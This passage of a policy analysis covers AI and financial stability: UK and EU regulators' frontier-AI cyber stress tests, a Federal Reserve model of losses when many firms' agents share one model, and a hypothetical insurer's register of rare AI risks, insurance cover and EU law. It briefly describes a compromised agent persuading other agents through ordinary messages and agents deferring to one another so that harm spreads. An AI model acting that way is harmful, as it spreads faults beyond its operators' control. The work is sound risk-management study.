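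The Committee had also accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. Wiles (2026), in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, reports that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury rejected this description and emphasised that existing rules apply to AI. The Bank has since planned a test in more detail, which is some evidence against the charge, although the test concerns cyberattacks rather than the market shocks the MPs asked about.

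The MPs also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would allow financial regulators to oversee the services they provide to the sector. The Treasury had not designated any by April, though Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the Treasury expected to make its first decisions this year. Such oversight would be useful for a sector-wide test because a provider knows when it changes a model and which customers receive the change. Insurers could answer every question in the test honestly without knowing that they had all received the same update.

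### Testing for cyberattacks that use AI

The Bank announced in the November edition of its Financial Stability Report that its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a scenario with frontier AI, meaning the most capable models (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). The test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to incidents and restore their services. In a separate exercise this month, financial authorities are due to practise coordinating their response to several such incidents at once. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms thought frontier AI's cyber abilities would have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

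*When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, explains that AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, so attackers need less expertise, time and money. The models can also help defenders find weaknesses and respond to attacks faster.

In July, the Bank of England considered three possible futures, because nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI. In the best one, defenders repair weaknesses as fast as attackers find them. In the middle one, large firms protect themselves well, but attackers disrupt many firms at once through a small shared supplier, a common piece of software, or the energy or telecoms network. In the worst one, known weaknesses pile up faster than anyone can repair them, and attackers exploit the same ones at several firms. Suppliers may then be unable to help all their customers at once.

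Even in the best future, firms have to repair their software more often, and each repair can cause an outage. Suppose 1% of repairs stop the insurer's claims system for half a day. This happens about once in eight years if the insurer makes one repair a month, but two or three times a year if it makes one every working day, even if no attack succeeds. The insurer could test for this without any special knowledge of AI.

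International and European authorities are also focusing on cyberattacks. In an August letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, Andrew Bailey, who is governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). He asked firms and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several firms or at a supplier they share.

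*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) is pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The ECB has good reason to do so, since its latest supervisory review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). Its concerns also go beyond cyberattacks. ECB official Cornelia Holthausen says in Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) that rapid advances in AI pose several risks to financial stability.

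The European Systemic Risk Board monitors the EU's financial system as a whole and can issue warnings, but it does not supervise individual firms. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reports calls for European authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and address large technology companies' poor record of fixing their software. Others made these calls, and they do not represent decisions by the Board.

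### Testing the AI that firms use

As the authorities describe them, none of these exercises starts with firms' own AI giving wrong answers. The closest was an October simulation in which the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group examined disruption at a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter. A similar exercise could test how insurers cope when their AI agents go offline, but not when the agents' performance degrades unnoticed.

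US regulators have started to ask banks about this kind of failure, but each bank's answer covers only that bank. Anand and colleagues report that the Federal Reserve and two other regulators are asking banks about their use of advanced models, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

The Bank of England's research on trading agents covers many firms at once. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank's concern that AI agents could amplify swings in financial markets, especially if they react to similar information. The Bank and its international counterparts want to find out, through the simulations Breeden describes, when such agents "herd", or all trade in the same direction, and whether different goals could prevent it. Asking managers what they would do, as in the private-markets exercise, would be less informative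 here because a manager may not know how an AI agent would trade in a crisis the agent has never encountered.

Supervisors have a reasonable case for waiting before they run a full exercise on AI. In April, Breeden wrote that firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, although the risk was likely to increase, perhaps quickly. But the private-markets exercise will take more than a year from launch to final report. The insurer's provider updates its models about once a month, so the models could change a dozen times before a similar exercise on AI produced results.

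A supervisor could start with a much smaller test, sending ten insurers the same 10,000 old claims, with standard policy terms so that each claim has one correct answer. If each insurer's AI gets 100 claims wrong, all ten report an error rate of 1%. Only the supervisor can see whether the errors fall on 1,000 different claims or on the same 100. It could then ask each insurer how many claims it would hand to people if a shared model had been wrong for a month, and compare the total with the number of people available.

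### A model of AI agents and financial stability

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, have developed a mathematical theory of what happens when many firms' agents share a model. Their paper is preliminary and represents only their own views. They begin with a single agent and adapt the formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the chance of default times the share of the loan that the bank would lose times the amount outstanding. For an agent, this becomes:

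expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × reach

If the insurer has a 2% chance each year of a fault that causes 5,600 overpayments of £2,000, the expected harm is 0.02 × 5,600 × £2,000, or £224,000 a year.

Nagaraj and Lee then consider many agents that share the same model. The table illustrates their main result with invented figures. Each insurer has about a 2% chance of failing in any year and loses £10 million if it does. In the last column, half of that chance comes from a shared model, so all the insurers fail together in 1% of years. The table shows the expected shortfall, which is the average loss per insurer in the worst 1% of years.

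| Number of insurers | All failures independent | Half of the risk from a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 million | £10 million |
| 10 | £2.1 million | £10 million |
| 100 | £0.7 million | £10 million |
| 1,000 | £0.3 million | £10 million |

Adding insurers reduces the effect of independent failures, but a shared failure sets a minimum loss that depends on how often it happens. If the insurers failed together in only 0.1% of years, the last figure in the table would be about £1.3 million instead of £10 million.

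Faults can also spread from agent to agent. An outbreak dies out below a certain threshold but can reach much of the network above it. In a simple case, if each affected agent passes the fault to an average of 0.5 others, one initial fault affects about two agents in total. At an average of 0.9 it affects about ten, and above 1 there may be no natural limit. Firms can slow the spread by separating groups of agents or using agents different enough that one attack doesn't work on all of them. Nagaraj and Lee add that cutting technical connections may not be enough, because a compromised agent could persuade others through ordinary messages. If agents defer to one another, harmful behaviour can multiply even without an attack.

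They conclude that only prevention, not monitoring, can protect a system against irreversible harm. This nearly restates their assumption that no review can intercept the irreversible action. The conclusion's importance depends on how much real harm fits that assumption. At the insurer, a review could intercept much of the harm, as long as payments leave in an evening batch and not by instant transfer. The insurer's daily payment limit of £4 million counts as prevention because it works even if nobody notices the fault.

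Attackers make sharing a model more dangerous. If the reward grows with the number of firms that use the model and the cost of the attack does not, a popular model becomes a better target. Nagaraj and Lee also show that firms will spend too little on prevention, because some of the benefit goes to others. Suppose that moving the checker to another provider costs the insurer £200,000 a year, prevents £150,000 of its own expected losses and saves each of nine competitors £10,000. The sector would be £40,000 a year better off overall, but the insurer would be £50,000 worse off. This is a good argument for regulation if the savings to others are real.

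Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting firms' dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. They have not fitted their equations to real deployments or markets, which they call the central open problem. That would require measuring how many firms share each model, how often shared faults occur, how easily they spread and how much of the harm is irreversible. Limits on sharing might also achieve less than the theory suggests, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

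### Health care, energy and government

Few other sectors have an authority that can collect comparable data from many organisations and add up their losses in pounds. The lack of such an authority is a bigger obstacle than the lack of data. The Bank also lacked data on private markets, which was one reason for its exercise, and it spent the first stage collecting them from participating institutions.

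Losses are harder to add up in health care, but a health ministry could count patients. Suppose ten hospitals use the same AI model to decide which emergency patients to treat first. Each receives 100 patients a day. Without the model, each can treat 70 and plans to send the other 30 to a neighbouring hospital. These plans work if only one hospital loses the model, but if all ten lose it at once, 300 patients a day have nowhere to go. The ministry could discover this by asking each hospital how many patients it would send away and where.

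Nagaraj and Lee's examples include agents that prioritise patients, so their theory is not limited to finance. They argue that harm by agents has no equivalent of capital, the money that a bank keeps to absorb losses. This is easiest to see in a hospital, which can't reverse a death by setting money aside. Their assumption about irreversible actions and their emphasis on prevention also suit a hospital better than an insurer.

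The energy sector may be the easiest place to copy the Bank's approach. Grid operators already monitor supply and demand across a whole network and plan for the sudden loss of a large power station. They could add a scenario in which many companies' trading agents make the same mistake, like the one Darius and colleagues described. The results would also interest financial supervisors. The Bank of England warns that disruption in energy or telecoms could quickly spread to finance, so a bank's stress test may be too mild if it assumes that power and phone services keep working throughout.

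A government can order all its departments to take part in a test, but it has no competitors to take over if they fail. Customers of an insurer that stops paying claims can buy their next policy elsewhere, but people whose benefits stop cannot apply to another state. The ministers who order the test may also be responsible for the weaknesses it reveals, so it would be better for an independent audit office to run it and publish the results.

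## How to keep rare risks in front of decision-makers

A supervisor can publish a serious finding, but someone inside each firm still has to act on it, and keep acting after a year without a loss. The hypothetical insurer has recorded in its risk register that the clerks' sample can lapse just as a faulty update arrives, and that its competitors may overpay at the same time. Both risks could easily end up ranked at the bottom.

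### Why rare risks drop off the register

Rare risks get dropped from the register partly because nothing happens for years, and a manager who wants to shorten it will start with entries that have cost nothing. But a few years without a failure are weak evidence that the risk is small. Suppose the risk manager thinks the annual chance of a failure is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%. After five years without one, the probability that it is 2% falls only from 50% to 48%. The insurer therefore needs a rule that nobody can remove an entry just because the failure hasn't happened. Retiring the agent would be a good reason to remove one, and a new control that has passed a test might be too. The manager should write down the reason so that a successor can reconsider it.

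Rare risks also get overlooked when several departments each hold a part of them. The head of claims already owns silent degradation, but needs the authority to stop the agent, hire temporary staff and demand figures from other departments. They also have a reason to play the risk down, since stopping the agent slows payments and raises the department's costs. The risk manager should therefore have to agree before the owner lowers a rating or closes an entry. Nobody at the insurer controls a fault in a model that ten insurers share, but the finance director can own the consequences, such as how long the insurer's money would last.

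Ratings based on averages cause a third problem. At the low end of the actuaries' estimates, a 0.4% annual chance of losing £2.8 million, the hail scenario costs an average of £11,000 a year, compared with £500,000 for small errors. (Multiplying ranks in a risk matrix can hide it in the same way.) The remedy is a short separate list, ranked by worst credible loss. This is the largest loss that somebody can trace step by step, assuming that controls fail in ways they really could. The insurer's list, again with invented figures, starts like this:

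| Failure | Worst credible loss | Chance in a year | Owner | Sign that triggers escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared model makes ten insurers overpay together | £100 million, enough to ruin the insurer | Blank, because one actuary estimates once in 20 years and the other once in 2,000 | Finance director | The provider or another insurer reports a fault in the model |
| A faulty update arrives while the sample has lapsed | £11.2 million | 0.4% to 5.8% | Head of claims | The daily report shows fewer than 200 checked claims |
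| The provider's service stays down for a month | £5 million | 0.2% to 2% | Head of IT | 10,000 claims are waiting |
| The agent accepts a forged valuation of a factory | £3 million | 1% to 5% | Head of fraud | A single payment exceeds £250,000 |

Anyone can imagine a ruinous failure, so such a list could fill with implausible ones, or with losses that departments exaggerate to get funding. The insurer can limit the list to ten entries and have somebody from another department check the path to each failure. Managers should use the list to decide what to discuss, but they still need the estimates of likelihood to decide what to spend.

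### When to escalate

People under pressure tend to wait for more evidence, so the insurer should agree in advance which signs will trigger a response. For an outage, the sign is a backlog of 10,000 claims, half the most it can tolerate. The backlog reaches that level after 3.3 working days, which leaves another 3.3 working days to respond before it reaches the limit.

The clerks' sample produces about five false alarms a year, and a chief executive who received them all would probably start to ignore them. The insurer can raise the alarm in two stages. After the first alarm, the head of claims decides whether to stop the agent, and the clerks check another 200 claims the same day. The chief executive hears about it only if the second sample also contains at least four errors. At the normal error rate, an alarm reaches the chief executive about once in 11 years. If 3% of payments are wrong,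 this happens on 73% of days.

The head of claims should be able to stop the agent without permission, because an unnecessary stop does less harm than a late one. On an ordinary day, a stop leaves 3,000 claims waiting, which the agent can clear the next day. A day of overpayments in the hail scenario could cost £800,000. Restarting the agent should also require the risk manager's agreement, because a head of claims with a growing backlog may want to restart it before anyone has confirmed the repair.

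### What the board sees

A board can't use a register with hundreds of rows, and a one-line summary such as "AI risk: amber, stable" gives it nothing to decide. A more useful entry would be: "The clerks took no sample in two of the last 13 weeks, one of them after a hailstorm. A faulty update that week could have cost us £4 million." The directors could then ask why the sample lapsed and what it would cost to prevent another lapse.

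The report can fit on two pages. It should list the ten rare risks in order of worst credible loss, and show which controls lapsed, what the latest tests found and which decisions the board has to make. If the owners of three risks explain them in detail at each quarterly meeting, the board covers all ten within a year, even if none of them has caused a loss.

The board also has to set the firm's risk appetite, which is how much risk the firm is willing to take. Baker Tilly, a consultancy, advises financial firms to define their risk appetite, responsibilities and decision-making processes, then build an inventory of their AI systems and a risk taxonomy. The insurer's board might require that it approve any AI risk with a worst credible loss above £10 million. It would then have to decide on the hail scenario but could leave the forged valuation to managers.

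### Avoid, reduce, transfer or accept

A firm can avoid a risk by giving up the activity that causes it, reduce it with controls, transfer the cost to somebody else, or accept it. The firm should record the options it rejected along with its decision, so the next manager doesn't have to repeat the argument. The table shows the insurer's record for the hail scenario.

| Option | What it would involve | Decision |
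|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Clerks decide all hail claims | Rejected, because 4,000 arrive each day and the clerks can decide 1,000 |
| Reduce | Temporary phone staff let the clerks keep sampling, and the system sends no payments without a completed sample | Approved, at £2,500 a week after a storm |
| Transfer | Insurance, or a contract that makes the provider liable | Open until an underwriter answers |
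| Accept | The insurer bears whatever loss remains | Approved for 12 months, or until the provider replaces the model |

A decision to "accept" a risk needs an end date, or acceptance becomes the default for every risk that nobody has dealt with. For example, the board could reasonably accept the shared provider for six months while the purchasing department asks the provider about past faulty updates. The actuaries need that information to judge whether moving the checker is worth £200,000 a year. If the provider hasn't answered by then, the board has to decide again, and the lack of an answer is a reason to move the checker.

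### Testing whether insurance would pay

"Transfer" is the easiest of the four options to record without achieving it. The insurer can check whether it has transferred the risk by sending the hail scenario to its own cyber insurer and asking for a written answer on whether the policy would pay.

Insurance may well not cover such a failure. *Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2025) compared seven common types of insurance policy with 15 categories of AI risk. Cyber policies gave the best cover, especially for data breaches, security weaknesses and technical failures. But insurance of any kind rarely covers an AI system's own actions unless a security failure led to them, and the hail scenario involves no security failure. Conventional policies also typically exclude discrimination claims, so they might not pay if customers sue because the agent refused claims written in a second language.

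Kenneally also compared 11 security controls that cyber insurers commonly require with 15 AI threats, and found an average gap of roughly 78%. Only two risks, security vulnerabilities and the abuse of AI resources, had both strong cover and reasonably effective controls. The ratings are Kenneally's own judgements and use no claims data, so the 78% is a rough figure. It is still useful to separate gaps in cover from gaps in controls, because a firm can meet every condition of its cyber policy and have few controls against failures of its AI.

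Insurance cover can also change. Some policies may pay for AI losses only because nobody thought to exclude them, which Kenneally calls "silent AI" exposure. Insurers have often added exclusions after large losses or new threats, as they did for asbestos, for terrorism after the September 2001 attacks and for viruses after the SARS outbreak. A firm should check for new AI exclusions each time it renews a policy. Some insurers now offer cover specifically for AI risks, though it remains a niche. Munich Re and Armilla AI sell guarantees of an AI system's performance, and Hiscox and QBE have added cover for several AI risks.

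Companies that sell cover for AI failures have good reason to be cautious, because a fault in a shared model could produce many claims at once. If one company covered all ten insurers in full and each lost £11.2 million, it would owe £112 million for a single faulty update. It could protect itself by capping its total payments for one event or by excluding failures of shared models, but either would weaken the cover when the ten insurers most needed it.

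Even a policy that pays may transfer only part of the loss. If it covers losses between £1 million and £6 million, it would pay £5 million in the hail scenario and leave the insurer with £6.2 million. The premium also gives some evidence of how the seller views the risk. At £250,000 a year, the seller would break even on a full payout once every 20 years, before expenses and profit. That 5% annual chance is near the top of the actuaries' range, so they should ask whether the seller expects more risk than they do or is charging heavily for its own uncertainty.

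### Revising the list from real cases

A taxonomy based on published advice can omit much of what happens in practice. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* tested this for responses to AI incidents. It started from an MIT taxonomy of measures against AI risk, whose four categories and 23 subcategories all came from published frameworks. The researchers gathered one news article for each of 9,705 entries from three incident collections and had a language model extract what people did after each incident. The model then drafted categories from batches of these actions. The researchers compared the drafts with the MIT taxonomy by hand and grouped whatever didn't match into new categories.

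The revised taxonomy has eight categories and 32 subcategories. The four new categories cover restrictions (such as switching off a feature), legal and regulatory action, financial measures (such as compensation), and denial. The researchers could classify 6,893 of the entries. The added subcategories account for 36.9% to 41.9% of the labels, depending on the collection. More than three-quarters of the classified entries have at least one of these subcategories.

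These figures describe responses, so they don't show that risk taxonomies are missing a similar share of risks. The study also did not check whether organisations carried out the responses or whether the responses worked. News articles mention lawsuits and apologies more often than quiet repairs, which probably increases the new categories' share.

The insurer can apply the same procedure to its own incidents, near misses and test results by collecting the cases that fit no existing category and looking for groups among them. But rare failures seldom form groups, and a second case could take decades to appear. A single case, or a scenario that has never happened, should get its own category if its worst credible loss would put it on the short list. The insurer should also revise the taxonomy when it gives the agent a new tool or changes provider, because its incident log has no cases from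 the new arrangement.

The study includes a category for denial, which it argues can prolong harm by delaying the information that courts, regulators and the public need. The insurer could decide now, and record in the register, who must check a sample of refused claims before the press office denies that the agent refused valid ones.

### What EU law requires of deployers

The rules differ by country, and the ones described earlier cover UK firms' important services. If the insurer also has a subsidiary in Germany, it comes under the EU AI Act and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on how financial firms manage their technology.

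Most of the AI Act's requirements for deployers concern "high-risk" systems and do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

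Every deployer already has a duty to support AI literacy. The 2026 amendment softened it, so a firm must take measures to develop its staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee a particular level. The insurer could meet part of this duty by training clerks to work out a payment before they see the agent's answer.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text of the postponed duties. Deployers of high-risk systems must:

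- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, with separate arrangements for financial firms
- suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- report serious incidents immediately

An insurer could comply with the Act and still be unprepared for a failure that ruins it. The insurer's agent may not count as high-risk, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and the agent pays claims for things like cars and houses. Even if the Act did apply, the hail scenario might not meet its definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption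 of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Refusing people's claims because of their language might qualify as such a breach, but overpaying 5,600 customers probably would not.

DORA is closer to the insurer's problem. According to the Bundesbank's *BAIT / DORA Supervisory requirements for IT and digital operational resilience*, DORA has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers technology risk management, major incident reporting, resilience testing and supplier risk. Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI* reports that the German regulator BaFin issued guidance in December 2025 on applying DORA to AI, aimed particularly at banks and insurers. PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* says that BaFin does not treat AI as a separate technology, so firms must assess an AI system by the same standards as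 their other systems. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) adds that firms must include AI fully in their existing governance, testing and supplier checks. A German subsidiary that kept its agent out of its ordinary technology risk management would have trouble defending that choice.

DORA also gives supervisors a view across firms. Each firm keeps a register of its technology contracts, and ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that supervisors collected these registers to identify critical suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that supervisors designated 19 suppliers for direct oversight, including large cloud companies, data centres and network providers. The first annual report on incidents under DORA shows why such oversight is needed, since suppliers and other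 third parties caused a third of technology failures, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026).

Specialist AI developers may be the next companies to come under direct supervision. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December thought this likely, and Seyfferth's *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (2026) reports the same expectation. Until that happens, the insurer has to get information about model updates through its own contract.

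### Agents from several providers

The AI Act does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Act's general definition of an AI system covers agents, but notes that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. An agent that runs on another company's model falls under two sets of rules, one for the model and one for the system built on it. If the insurer built its own agent on the rented model, the law may treat the insurer as the agent's provider as well as its deployer, which would give it many more duties if the system is high-risk.

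The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply its models, tools or services, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. But this rule applies only when one company supplies another. After a hailstorm, an insurer's agent might deal with a garage's booking agent and a customer's personal assistant, each from a different provider. None of these providers supplies the others, so they don't need an agreement. If the garage's agent misstates a price and the insurer's agent pays it, each provider could show that its own system followed its instructions, and nobody would have to investigate the exchange as a whole.

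Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A deployer could do the same and keep the inventory next to the register's column for who can stop each interaction. The insurer can also agree by contract with regular partners, such as garages, on who keeps the logs and who pays for a mistake. It can't do this with every customer's assistant, so it should limit what its agent accepts from those assistants. For instance, the agent could treat a repair price from an assistant as unconfirmed until the garage sends an invoice.

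### What firms do, and whether it reduces losses

Evidence on current practice is thin. In 2024, MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* reported that 62% of a panel of experts disagreed or strongly disagreed that organisations were sufficiently expanding their risk management to deal with AI. Panellists mentioned the speed of technical change, unclear risks and a shortage of expertise, especially in smaller firms. The poll measured opinions rather than what firms do, and it is now two years old. Companies' filings give more direct evidence. Allmendinger and colleagues found that an incident seldom led a company to disclose a type of risk it had previously left out, so it would be surprising if most firms carefully maintained private lists of failures that have never happened.

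There appears to be no published study linking fewer or smaller AI losses to keeping a separate list of rare risks, naming owners for them or reporting regularly to the board. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in 2024 that methods of managing AI risk were still "not proven to be effective".

It would be hard to prove that such a list reduces the risk of disaster. Suppose researchers followed 100 firms with a list and 100 without one for five years, and that each firm without a list had a 2% chance of a disaster each year. They would expect ten disasters among the firms without a list and, if the list halved the risk, five among the others. But even if the list made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the list's favour about 15% of the time. If many of the firms used the same model, their disasters would cluster and the comparison would be even less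 reliable.

Researchers could more easily measure what happens before a loss. They could plant errors in the payments of both groups and time how long each firm takes to stop its agent, or count the weeks in which each firm misses its checks. A firm that does better on these measures might still suffer a disaster of another kind, but researchers would at least learn whether keeping the list changes what people do.
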